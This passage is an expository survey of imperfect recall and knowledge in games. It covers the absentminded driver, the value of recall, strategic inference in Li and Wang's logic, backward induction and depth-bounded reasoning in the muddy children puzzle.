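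The two points at which the player guesses form one information set, so a strategy must specify the same guess at both. The best strategy, here called plan R, is to stop if Nature moves left, continue if Nature moves right, and guess right. It yields 2 after left and 4 after right, an average of 3. Plan L, continuing only after left and then guessing left, averages 2.5. Always stopping yields 2, and always continuing averages at most 0.5. Randomising cannot improve on 3, because it can beat every fixed plan only if the player may pass through the same information set twice, which cannot happen in this game.

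Suppose the player has adopted plan R and Nature moves left. The plan is to stop and take 2, but the player can see that Nature moved left and would get 3 by continuing and guessing left. A player who switches to plan L at this point, and keeps plan R whenever Nature moves right, averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, the same as a player who never forgets Nature's move.

A player who cannot tell the two guessing points apart should not be able to guess left at one and right at the other. In *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997), Halpern explained what goes wrong. If players always know which plan they are following and may change it, then a player who has switched is following plan L when guessing, and a player who has not switched is following plan R. Remembering the current plan is enough to tell the points apart, even though the tree places them in one information set.

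A model can represent this by making the player's current plan part of the situation. There is then no link between "Nature moved left and I am now on plan L" and "Nature moved right and I am still on plan R". Li and Wang's update does not remove this link for a forgetful player, because without the memory condition only the latest move and the game information count, and both are the same in the two cases. Knowledge of one's own strategy is therefore a source of knowledge separate from earlier knowledge, observation and the rules. Halpern makes the broader point in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that information sets cannot represent a player's beliefs about other players' strategies either.

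A plan can be informative even if the player never switches plans. Under plan R, the player continues only if Nature moves right, so a player who reaches the guess, remembers the plan and has followed it can conclude that Nature moved right. This resembles a strategic inference, but the strategy is the player's own, so the player can make it without reasoning about other people's goals.

The same inference makes it dangerous to forget a switch. Suppose the player switches to plan L after Nature moves left but remembers only plan R when guessing. The player then concludes that Nature moved right, guesses right and gets −6. Halpern and Pass therefore call switching meaningless for a player who will not remember having switched.

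None of this arises under perfect recall in the game-theoretic sense. All the nodes in an information set then follow the same earlier moves by the player who acts there, so the player's plan is compatible with all of them or with none. Remembering the plan therefore does not help the player tell the nodes apart.

Whether a real person could average 3.5 depends on what they forget. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a reply to critics, describes an officer who can see the battlefield but cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery, though the officer can still send an order to open fire. Similarly, someone may be unable to memorise a detailed report but able to remember the conclusion they drew from it. This person could average 3.5. The limit of 3 applies to someone who can remember a plan made in advance but not a decision made along the way.

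### Forgetting the plan

A player who forgets the plan but remembers the rules and payoffs might work out the best plan again. With perfect recall this always works, because if several moves are equally good, any of them will do. It also works in the match-nature game above, where plan R is the only best plan. When it is time to guess, the player works out plan R, concludes that Nature must have moved right, and guesses right.

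Halpern and Pass show that this can fail when there is a tie. Suppose the payoffs after Nature moves right become −6 for guessing left and 3 for guessing right, making the two halves of the game mirror images. Plans L and R then both average 2.5. If the player chooses plan R, Nature moves right and the player continues, then at the guess the player has forgotten both Nature's move and the plan. Working through the game again gives two best plans, one ending with a left guess and the other with a right guess, and the tree provides no basis for choosing between them.

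Guessing by coin toss yields (3 − 6)/2 = −1.5 on average, while stopping would have yielded 2. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player who expects to forget the plan might therefore stop regardless of what Nature does. Always stopping yields 2, half a point less than the player would average by remembering which of the two plans they chose. A rule such as "in a tie, continue only after right" would also solve the problem, but the player would have to remember the rule.

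### The absentminded driver

The player in the other game is sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

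Both exits belong to one information set, and a single trip can pass through it twice. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. Bonanno's textbook definition of an information set rules it out, and it cannot happen to Li and Wang's players either, because they always know how many moves have taken place. The driver need not have a bad memory, however. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that someone might have a perfect picture of every intersection in mind and still be unable to infer that they are at the 17th.

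Let p be the probability with which the driver leaves the highway whenever he reaches an exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability (1 − p)p, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, which has probability (1 − p)². His expected payoff is

4(1 − p)p + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 2 − 6p, so the payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. He would get 1 by never exiting and 0 by always exiting. Randomising helps because he can't otherwise act differently at the two exits.

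He now sets off and reaches an exit. Under his plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, three-fifths of his arrivals are at the first exit, so he gives probability 3/5 to being there. He considers exiting with some new probability p from now on. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 1 + 2p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Altogether, he expects

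3/5 × (1 + 2p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (1 + 3p) = 1 + 2.4p − 1.8p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 1/3. He wants to change his plan even though his preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing new, since he already knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

The conflict also arises if the driver cannot randomise, and Piccione and Rubinstein think it is strongest in this case. His best plan is then never to exit, which gives him 1. When he reaches an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2. But if this reasoning makes him exit now, it would have made him exit the first time too. He must therefore be at the first exit, where he ought to continue.

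The figure of 3/5 comes from counting arrivals, a method Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) also use. Their forgetful passenger always passes one place and passes another half the time, and so gives probability 2/3 to being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that counts each trip once and divides its probability equally among the exits the driver passes. Under the driver's original plan, this rule gives the first exit probability 2/3. He would then want to exit with probability 7/12, so he still prefers to change his plan. The conflict would disappear only if he were certain that he was at the first exit.

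Counting trips also exposes a player to bets that lose money on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a traveller passes one checkpoint or two, and all the checkpoints look alike. A traveller who counts trips gives probability 1/2 to the one-checkpoint route, and so accepts a bet that pays $1.10 on that route and loses $1 on the other. If someone offers the bet at every checkpoint, the traveller wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

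Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that counting arrivals has its own odd consequence. In the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at an exit he would refuse it because he now values the same plan at 1.6.

### What the driver can change

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox, because the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. He decides what to do at the other exit when he is there, by the same reasoning. Suppose he expects to exit there with probability 1/3, so that he is now at the first exit with probability 3/5. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, so continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two values are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.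 An exit probability of 1/3 is the only one for which this is true.

Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who changes his mind should treat the change as a single event that reveals nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. The difficulty is more concrete in the match-nature game, where an inferior plan passes the test. Suppose the player follows plan L with the original payoffs. If Nature moves right and the player changes only his current move, continuing instead of stopping, he will still guess left and get −2 instead of 2. If Nature moves left, stopping would give him 2 instead of 3. Neither change helps, so plan L passes, although plan R is better by half a point.

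Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that a forgetful player can coordinate moves only at the planning stage. That is reasonable, but it means that the test can check a good plan but can't find one. Itzhak Gilboa's version, which treats the driver as two independent agents, has a related problem. One of its solutions matches the driver's best plan, but in another, one agent always exits and the other never does. If each agent is equally likely to come first, this second solution has an expected payoff of 2, which no single driver can achieve.

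Halpern and Pass hold the driver to the plan he made in the bar. Their version of sequential equilibrium makes two changes to the usual test of whether a plan is still the best available:

- They evaluate a plan from the point where the player first enters the information set. For the driver this is always the first exit, so the expression to maximise is again 1 + 2p − 3p² and the answer is 1/3.
- They allow only those switches that result in a proper strategy. In the match-nature game, a player who sees Nature move left may not change the guess, because the same guess also has to serve after Nature moves right.

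Plan L would still qualify with these changes alone. Halpern and Pass therefore let the player reconsider several information sets together. The player can then gain by switching from plan L to plan R, changing what they do after left and after right at the same time. Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has a sequential equilibrium in this sense and that no player can gain by departing from it alone. They also prove that their definition agrees with the standard one when players have perfect recall.

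Halpern proposed in 1997 that the driver should assume he is reconsidering for the first time. Piccione and Rubinstein found this hard to make sense of, because a driver at an exit has no evidence that it is the first. Halpern and Pass avoid the objection by using the chances, calculated in the bar, that the driver reaches each exit, rather than his beliefs about where he is. These chances are 1 and 2/3, and they need not add up to 1.

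Halpern and Pass raise a better objection themselves. A player who has seen Nature move left knows that they will never have to guess after a move right, so it is unclear why they should care what would happen there. Halpern and Pass answer that a player who can reconsider, and will remember having done so, is playing a different game. To model it, they have Nature offer the driver, with a small probability, one chance to reconsider at each exit. As this probability shrinks towards zero, the best plan made in the bar approaches exiting with probability 1/3 normally and 2/3 after an offer. These probabilities don't conflict, because the driver knows whether they have received an offer.

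Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim to have a solution. They accept that the driver should commit to the best plan made in advance, but argue that the game tree leaves too much unspecified, including when he decides, whether he can change his mind, and whether a change also binds him later. Aumann and his co-authors objected that Piccione and Rubinstein had not described a concrete scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that this was like asking for a real example of the barber in the barber paradox, who shaves exactly those people who never shave themselves.

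The comparison helps their critics more than it helps them, since the usual conclusion about the barber is that he cannot exist. The driver's preference for exiting with probability 2/3 depends on a similar impossibility if he reasons this way at every exit. His belief of 3/5 that he is at the first exit assumes that he used the old plan there. If he had already switched, that belief would be 3/4, and he would want to exit with probability 1/2. Only an exit probability of 5/9 remains his choice when he assumes he uses it at every exit, and its expected payoff is about 1.19, less than the old plan's 4/3. A driver who exited with probability 2/3 every time would get 1, the same as if he never exited. Switching to 2/3 makes sense only for someone who rarely gets a chance to reconsider.

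### What perfect recall is worth

With perfect recall, the driver would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4, three times what his best plan gives him without it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) calls this ratio the value of recall. To calculate it, the paper splits information sets only as far as perfect recall requires, so that the player remembers everything they once knew but learns nothing else. In one of its examples, a forgetful player can get 2/3, the same player with perfect recall gets 3/2, and a player who also sees a chance move gets 2. The value of recall is therefore 9/4. Dividing 2 by 2/3 would give 3, but that would include the gain from seeing the chance move, which the forgetful player never saw.

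The ratio can be arbitrarily large, but Berker and colleagues prove that for a single player who plays optimally, the whole loss comes from absentmindedness and chance moves. A player loses nothing in a game with neither, because the player can pick the best ending in the tree and follow the path to it. The path enters each information set at most once, so one plan can include every move on it. The driver cannot do this because he would have to continue and exit at the same information set. In the match-nature game, chance picks one of two paths, and the player has to make the same guess on both. The main theorem in *The Value of Recall* shows that the upper bounds for these two kinds of loss combine when a game has both.

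Perfect recall can also make everyone worse off when there are other players. In another of their examples, Alice can let an investment bot handle her money after a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, she catches it and receives a little compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps everything. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over does best to cooperate throughout, because cheating would probably get it caught. Alice can therefore trust it. A bot with perfect recall would behave during the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and declines to use the bot, so both lose the gains from investing.

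Schlegel and Sun propose "conditional recall," which lets players obtain this advantage during play by committing to forget. Formally, they add a move, X, to a game with perfect recall. A player may take X once, before making another move. X leaves the payoffs unchanged but merges some of the player's later information sets, and the player cannot later remember what X has erased.

The commitment is credible because the other players see the player take X. The player also remembers taking it, and so knows that something is missing. One of Schlegel and Sun's examples is a bargainer who erases earlier offers and can no longer use them to build a reputation for toughness. In Alice's case, a bot with perfect recall would benefit from an X that made it unable to tell whether the trial was over, provided Alice saw the bot take X.

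### The cost of finding a good plan

Deciding what to remember is a hard problem. Berker and colleagues show that even approximating the value of recall is NP-hard in one-player games. Choosing how best to use a limited amount of extra recall is also NP-hard, even if the optimal strategy for each choice is given.

One-player games with forgetting are NP-hard in general, but *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) describes an easier kind, in which players forget only their own past moves. Such a player remembers where they moved but not what they chose, and an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time. If the plan involves no randomising, a player who remembers it can work out everything they have forgotten, because the plan includes the move for each of those points. The paper's main result is that any forgetting without absentmindedness can be recast in this form. The recast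 game may be exponentially larger, so recasting does not remove the difficulty.

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, replace forgetful players with equivalent players who have perfect recall. Their method covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and players know how many moves have taken place. It also applies to teams, since two bridge partners are like one player who forgets one hand while playing the other. The size of the resulting representation grows at most in proportion to

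|H| × (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹,

where |H| is the number of nodes in the original game, b is the largest number of moves available at any point, and k measures how much a player can forget. With two moves at each point, the multiplier is 9 for k = 1 and 729 for k = 5. Carminati and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about computation, no method can confine the difficulty to k alone.

Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, start from the fact that a forgetful player's expected payoff is always a polynomial in the probabilities the player chooses, as it was for the driver. To prove that a payoff is the highest possible, one can try to write the shortfall from it as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. For the driver, one square is enough:

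4/3 − (1 + 2p − 3p²) = 3(p − 1/3)².

The right-hand side is zero at p = 1/3 and positive everywhere else, so no plan yields more than 4/3. Larger games may need more complicated expressions, which the method tries in stages of increasing size. Zheng and colleagues prove that for one player without absentmindedness, the method reaches the exact answer by a stage that depends on the number of information sets. The stages can require a very large amount of computation, so this guarantee does not make the general problem easy.

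Forgetting can also save computation. Texas hold'em has too many possible hands for a program to plan for each one, so programmers group similar hands and have the program play every hand in a group the same way. The leading methods, which programs such as Libratus and Pluribus used to beat human experts, group hands only by their present strength and prospects and discard how they developed. A hand that was strong from the start may therefore be grouped with one that became strong on the last card.

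Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested in *KrwEmd* whether this discards too much. Their method also compares hands by what their chances of winning were in earlier rounds. Its measure preserves about 90 per cent of the distinctions that a complete history would allow, with much less data. In a poker variant called Numeral211 Hold'em, they found that programs using some history played better than programs using none, even when both sorted hands into the same number of groups. The improvement therefore came from choosing better what to forget.

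## Leaving out inferences from other players' goals

A player who remembers their own plan can sometimes use it to work out what has happened. Using another player's plan in this way is a strategic inference, which the players in Li and Wang's model never make. They know what the rules allow everyone to do but have no information about what anyone wants.

Li and Wang show what this leaves out with a version of the two-move game in which player 1's move is hidden and player 1 strictly prefers both outcomes that can follow a to both outcomes that can follow b. For instance, player 1 might receive $10 for playing a and only $1 for winning. Player 2 still wins by answering a with d and b with c. If player 2 knows player 1's preferences and knows that player 1 is rational, player 2 can conclude that the slip of paper says a, and win by playing d. This takes very little reasoning, because a is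 better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 needn't consider what player 1 expects.

Li and Wang's update nevertheless keeps the link between the situation after a and the situation after b. The no-miracles condition requires this because player 2 did not see the move and receives the same game information in both situations. The update therefore excludes strategic inference without an extra clause.

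### Three ways to be limited

"Limited reasoning power" could also describe two other weaknesses. Players might reason only a few steps about one another, as in level-k models, where each player expects the others to think less deeply. Or they might fail to draw logical consequences from what they know, and so lack logical omniscience.

Li and Wang's players can follow chains of any length, such as "Ann knows that Cath knows that Bob knows", and they know every logical consequence of what they know. So a player who knew the rules of chess would know before the first move whether White could force a win.

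A person can have any of these limits without the others. A poker novice who takes every raise as a sign of strength is making a strategic inference, something Li and Wang's ideal logicians cannot do. The novice may also never wonder what the opponent thinks of them, and may overlook simple consequences of the cards on the table. Modeling this novice would require almost completely reversing Li and Wang's assumptions.

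### Ann's reasons for betting

In the earlier betting game, Ann could bet only with a 2 or a 3. Suppose now that she may bet with any card, but Bob is sure that she would never risk her chips on the 1. The deal is 321, and Ann bets in front of everyone. Bob holds the 2, so before the bet he could not exclude 123. After the bet he excludes it and correctly concludes that the deal is 321, as he did when the rules forbade Ann to bet with the 1.

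But suppose that the deal is 123 and Ann bluffs. Bob sees the same bet, draws the same conclusion and is wrong. Cath holds the 3, so if she shares his opinion of Ann, she wrongly concludes that the deal is 213. Bob and Cath are then each certain that the other has the 1, which Ann is holding.

| Bob's reason for excluding 123 | After a bet in 321, Bob concludes | After a bet in 123, Bob concludes |
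|---|---|---|
| The rules forbid betting with the 1 | 321 (correct) | This bet cannot happen |
| Bob thinks Ann never bluffs | 321 (correct) | 321 (wrong) |
| None, as in Li and Wang's update | 321 or 123 | 321 or 123 |

In the middle row, Bob's only link from 123 leads to 321, so when the deal is 123 he falsely believes it is 321. In the bottom row, he knows only that Ann either has the 3 or has bet with the 1. This is less informative, but it is true however Ann plays, and anyone with an opinion about her bluffing can add it afterwards.

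### The case for leaving motives out

Li and Wang simply state the restriction, but one can build a case for it from three premises.

The simplest reason for the exclusion is that knowledge must be true. Li and Wang's logic includes the axiom Kᵢp → p, which Bob's conclusion would violate in 123. This premise is sound, but it does not justify the whole exclusion. In the game with the $10 reward, Li and Wang stipulate that player 2 *knows* that player 1 is rational, so the conclusion that player 1 played *a* cannot be false. Where a conclusion is not guaranteed to be true, a modeller could still include it as a belief.

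Another premise is that a modeller should settle what information players have before applying a theory of rational play. A strategy assigns a move to each information set, so the modeller needs the information sets before asking which strategies are good. If the information sets included conclusions about what rational players do, they would change with every new theory of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes uncertainty about which moves players have made from uncertainty about what the other players will do and what they are thinking.

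Vilks (1999), in *A Logic for Changing Beliefs with Applications to Reasoning about Choice*, shows that mixing the two stages leads to a contradiction even for one person. Someone prefers the first of two actions and considers both possible. They are rational in the sense that they take the action they prefer among those they consider possible. If they know all this about themselves, they can deduce that they will not take the second action. But then they no longer consider it possible, which contradicts the assumption that they consider both possible. Vilks removes the contradiction by giving beliefs a time. At stage 0 the person considers both actions possible, and at stage 1 they know that they will not take the second and remember having considered it possible. This premise seems to deserve the most weight, though it supports postponing strategic inference more than banning it.

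The remaining premise is that a model with strategic inferences presupposes the solution it should help to find. For example, suppose Ann and Bob have each put one chip in the pot, while Cath holds the third card and only watches. Ann may bet one more chip. Bob can then give up the pot or match the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If Ann passes, the higher card wins the pot as it stands.

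Suppose Bob takes every bet as proof that Ann is not bluffing, and so gives up when he holds the 2. Ann should then bluff when she holds the 1, because passing would certainly lose her one chip. A bluff wins one chip if Bob has the 2 and loses two if he has the 3, so on average she loses only half a chip. But if Bob always matches her bet with the 2, a bluff always loses two chips, so she should stop bluffing, and then he should stop matching.

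Neither player can gain by departing from the following solution. Ann always bets with the 3, never with the 2, and one time in three with the 1. Bob always matches with the 3, never with the 1, and one time in three with the 2. When Bob holds the 2, a bet raises the probability that Ann has the 3 from 1/2 to 3/4, but it does not make him certain. A modeller who deleted 123 on the assumption that Ann would not bluff could not have found this solution, because Ann sometimes bluffs in it.

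In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul attribute several paradoxes to confusing the conclusions of an analysis with assumptions about behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the two players are in identical positions and will presumably make the same choice, so some people infer that each should cooperate because the other will then do the same. Dekel and Gul reply that a player who considers departing from the expected choice cannot assume that the other will depart too. Similarly, "Ann never bluffs" doesn't help us work out what would happen if she did. This circularity is a serious problem in poker but disappears when one move is better whatever the others do, as in the game with the $10 reward.

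### What skilled players would lose

Much of skilled play consists of the inferences that Li and Wang exclude. Poker players infer opponents' hands from their bets, and bridge players ask why an opponent led a particular card. Players need these inferences even more in cooperative games, such as the one with the two spies and the bomb.

Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, study Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and try to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5. Suppose a team has agreed that pointing out a single card means recommending that it be played. A player who hears "this card is red" then learns that the card is playable, although the hint itself gives only its colour.

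Sierra Miranda and Studer show that the player who acts also has to know how the partner will interpret the action. In the position they analyse, player a can safely make a certain move only if a knows that b knows a's strategy, because a relies on b to draw the right conclusion. They also show that several agents can solve the problem of agreeing on one of two values only if their strategies are common knowledge.

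These examples count heavily against Li and Wang's model as a description of good players, since under the model the second spy would have to guess. They are a much weaker objection to using the model to find out what players can learn from the rules and their own observations alone.

### Adding expected strategies

Li and Wang suggest strengthening their players by including expected strategies in the epistemic model. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, similarly make each player's strategy part of the state, so their logic can express what a player would know if they knew another player's strategy.

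In the original betting game with three active players and no restriction on bets, suppose that Ann's strategy is either honest (she bets with a 2 or a 3 and passes with the 1) or bold (she always bets). A situation now consists of a deal and a strategy, so there are twelve at the start. When Ann moves, the update keeps only the situations in which her strategy prescribes that move. The usual three conditions then determine the links.

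Suppose the deal is 321 and Ann bets. If Bob knows that she is honest, he knows the deal. If he doesn't know her strategy, he considers three situations possible:

- The deal is 321 and Ann is honest.
- The deal is 321 and Ann is bold.
- The deal is 123 and Ann is bold.

Bob then knows that Ann has the 3 if she is honest, but he does not know the deal. If she had passed, everyone would have learned that she was honest and had the 1. In Li and Wang's original version, a pass reveals nothing about the cards.

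The players' memory is the same as before. The no-miracles condition also still holds, because the update removes whole situations, as it does when the rules forbid a move, and keeps all links between the remaining ones.

Logicians call a semantics "informed" when players know one another's strategies and "uninformed" when they do not. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) describes an informed player as eliminating histories inconsistent with the known strategy. Sierra Miranda and Studer allow cases in between, using sequences of players to list who knows whose strategy. "Bob, Ann" means Bob knows Ann's strategy, and "Ann, Bob, Ann" means Ann knows that he does. Making a strategy common knowledge requires infinitely many sequences.

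Sierra Miranda and Studer's players also have perfect recall, but a bluff can cause a different problem. If Ann departs from a strategy that Bob supposedly knows, no situation remains possible for him, so he counts as knowing everything, including contradictions. The guarantee that what a player knows is true therefore holds only if this has not happened.

### Rationality in a simultaneous game

Teammates can agree on the strategies they expect from each other, but opponents usually have to infer them from one another's preferences. Fitting's *Reasoning About Games* treats the game tree as only a partial description of a game and adds a separate assumption that players are rational, meaning that a player who knows which move is best, given what they know, plays it. Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge.

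In *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Bonanno (2012) uses a game in which two players choose at the same time. Player 1 picks a column and player 2 picks a row. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 6, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| f | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| g | 4, 1 | 0, 2 | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |
| h | 3, 0 | 5, 1 | 4, 0 | 6, 1 |

Bonanno calls a choice irrational if the player believes that some other choice would be better against everything the opponent might do. The players can then reason as follows:

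- Player 2 will not choose h, because g is better against every column.
- Player 1 knows this and will not choose D, because C is better against e, f and g.
- Player 2 knows that player 1 has got this far and will not choose g, because f is better against A, B and C.
- Player 1 knows this in turn and will not choose C, because A is better against e and f.

Each step adds a level of knowledge about the other player's rationality. The process ends with only A and B left for player 1, and e and f for player 2. Each player has halved the number of choices they consider possible for the other without observing anything.

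Bonanno proves that the surviving choices are exactly those compatible with common belief in rationality, and that, under this definition, common knowledge of rationality rules out nothing more. In each of the four remaining outcomes, one player would have chosen differently if they had known the other's choice. With A and e, for example, player 2 would have preferred f, but if player 2 had chosen f, player 1 would have preferred B.

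### Backward induction in a sequential game

Another of Bonanno's games has up to three moves. Player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and then player 1 chooses again. Both players see every move.

| Play | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 continues, player 2 stops | 0 | 2 |
| Both continue, then player 1 stops | 3 | 1 |
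| Both continue, then player 1 continues again | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At the last move, player 1 would stop and take 3 instead of 2. Player 2 would then get 1 by continuing, so player 2 would stop and take 2. Player 1 would then get 0 by continuing, so player 1 stops at once and takes 1. Both players would have done better if both had continued. Longer games of this kind are called centipede games.

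Bonanno shows that common belief in rationality at the start does not guarantee this result. Suppose player 2 expects player 1 to stop at once, but player 1 continues. Player 2 now believes that player 1 will also continue at the last move, so player 2 continues in the hope of getting 4. Player 1 then stops and takes 3. Each move was rational given what the player believed when making it. The players also started with common belief in rationality, but that did not determine what player 2 would believe after a surprise.

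Player 2's first belief was false, so it was not knowledge. If the players have common knowledge that every move actually made is rational, player 1 must stop at once in this game. They know that player 1 would not continue at the last move, so player 2 could not rationally continue at the move before it, and player 1 therefore could not rationally continue at the first move.

However, common knowledge of rationality does not always lead to the backward-induction result. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a game by Halpern, based on work by Robert Stalnaker, in which backward induction has both players continue to the end and receive 3 each. Player A can stop at once even though the players' rationality is common knowledge. If A continued, B would become unsure what A would do at the last move and could then reasonably stop. A knows this and therefore stops at the first move.

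Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny raised a different objection. If player 2 knows everything player 1 knows, player 2 can work out that a rational player 1 would stop at once. Player 2 therefore cannot have a turn and still know that rationality is common knowledge. But Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such results seem to conflict because they rest on different views of how players should change their minds after an unexpected move. Perfect recall does not settle this, since player 2 can remember the whole game and still wonder what the unexpected move reveals about player 1.

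### Not knowing how others reason

Backward induction can also fail without any surprise. Vilks considers a centipede game with four moves, in which player 1 moves first and third and player 2 moves second and fourth. At each of the first three moves, the player whose turn it is prefers stopping to having the other player stop at the next move. At the fourth move, player 2 prefers stopping to continuing.

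Vilks represents a player's beliefs at each stage of reasoning as a set of statements. Both players draw all the consequences that follow by elementary logic, but neither has to know that the other does. Vilks assumes that both players know the game, the preferences and the conditions for rational choice, that both know that both know this, and so on for three levels. These assumptions are enough to make player 1 stop at once in the standard logic of belief, but not in Vilks's logic.

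To conclude that player 2 will stop at the fourth move, player 1 must know that player 2 knows what continuing would lead to. Since this is the last move, for player 2 this amounts to knowing that player 2 will continue if and only if player 2 continues. Player 2 must know something so trivial, but player 1 may not know that player 2 knows it. Player 1 therefore cannot predict the fourth move, so the backward reasoning cannot start.

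Vilks closes the gap by assuming that the two players begin with the same beliefs and reason in exactly the same way. Given suitable assumptions about what they know at later stages of their reasoning, player 1 then stops at once. Vilks admits that this is a drastic simplification.

It is hard to imagine a real player doubting that an opponent grasps a statement of the form "p if and only if p". Vilks suggests that such doubt becomes realistic in longer games, where the opponent might have to complete a difficult calculation. A chess player who has found a forced win twelve moves deep may not know whether the opponent has seen it too.

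## How many steps of reasoning about others a player can take

A chess player may be unsure how far an opponent's reasoning goes, and so wonder whether the opponent has seen a forced win. The muddy children puzzle is convenient for studying such doubts because each additional muddy child adds exactly one step to the reasoning.

The children again see one another's faces but not their own, and their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. In each round, they all answer truthfully at the same time, and everyone hears the answers. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) proves by induction that if k children are muddy, the muddy children first say yes in round k, and the clean children first say yes in round k + 1.

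### One, two and three muddy children

Let the children be Ann, Bob and Cath, and suppose that Ann is muddy.

If she is the only muddy child, she sees two clean faces. She knows somebody is muddy, so it must be her, and she says yes in round 1. She doesn't need to think about what the others know.

If Bob is muddy too, both of them say no in round 1. Ann can then reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. She therefore says yes in round 2, after one step of reasoning about Bob.

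If all three are muddy, Ann has to think about Bob thinking about Cath. Suppose Ann were clean. Bob would then see mud only on Cath, and he would reason that if he were clean too, Cath would have said yes in round 1. Since she said no, he would say yes in round 2. But he says no, so Ann knows that she is muddy and says yes in round 3.

In *Depth-bounded epistemic logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) limit this count by giving each player a depth. A player of depth d can know a statement only if it contains at most d layers of knowledge. At depth 0, Ann can know that Bob is muddy, but she needs depth 1 to know that Bob knows that Cath is muddy. The table shows when Ann first says yes, assuming that the others reason well enough and that she knows they do.

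| Muddy children | Ann has depth 0 | Ann has depth 1 | Ann has depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| 2 | Never | Round 2 | Round 2 |
| 3 | Never | Never | Round 3 |

With three muddy children, if Ann can reason only to depth 1, she learns nothing from the first round of "no" answers, because she can already see that everyone sees some mud. To learn from the second round, she would have to work out what Bob could have concluded from Cath's answer. That requires reasoning one level deeper than she can, so neither the second round nor any later one helps her.

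Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child needs a depth of at least k − 1 to solve the puzzle with k muddy children. In their version the children speak in turn, and taking in the statement "I don't know that I am muddy" uses up one unit of depth, because the statement is about knowledge. If Ann starts with depth 2, she has 0 left after Cath and then Bob say this, which is just enough to know the plain fact that she is muddy. A child without enough depth for an announcement misses it. Arthaud and Rinard also tried subtracting depth from every child for every announcement, but a child without enough depth then knew nothing at all, not even which of the others were muddy.

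Ann needs enough depth herself, and she also has to know something about the depth of the others. Suppose that only Ann and Bob are muddy and that both have depth 0. Cath, who is clean, can reason without limit and wrongly assumes that they can too. When they both say no in round 2, she concludes that each of them must see a second muddy face, which could only be hers, so in round 3 she says yes, wrongly believing that she is muddy. If she had known that their depth was 0, she would have learned nothing from their answers and would have avoided this mistake.

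With three muddy children, it is enough for Ann to know that her own depth is at least 2 and that Bob knows his is at least 1. Cath's depth does not matter, since the reasoning uses only the fact that she would have known she was muddy if she had been the only muddy child.

The same count explains why the father's announcement is needed. With two or more muddy children, everyone can already see that somebody is muddy. Yet in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses prove that without the announcement, the children would answer no forever. With three muddy children, Ann knows beforehand that Bob knows that somebody is muddy. She does not know that Bob knows that Cath knows it, because Ann might be clean for all she knows. If she were, Bob could not rule out that he was clean too, in which case Cath would see two clean faces. After the announcement, Ann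 does know that Bob knows that Cath knows it, if she has depth 2.

### Remembering the silences

A child with perfect recall remembers every round in which everyone said no, but she can solve the puzzle while remembering less. When all three children are muddy, Ann sees two muddy faces and knows that either two or three children are muddy. In both cases everyone sees at least one muddy face, so nobody can say yes in round 1. Ann could have predicted this, so she loses nothing by forgetting it. She learns only from round 2, when Bob and Cath would say yes if she were clean. In general, a muddy child who sees m muddy faces learns only from everyone saying no in round m.

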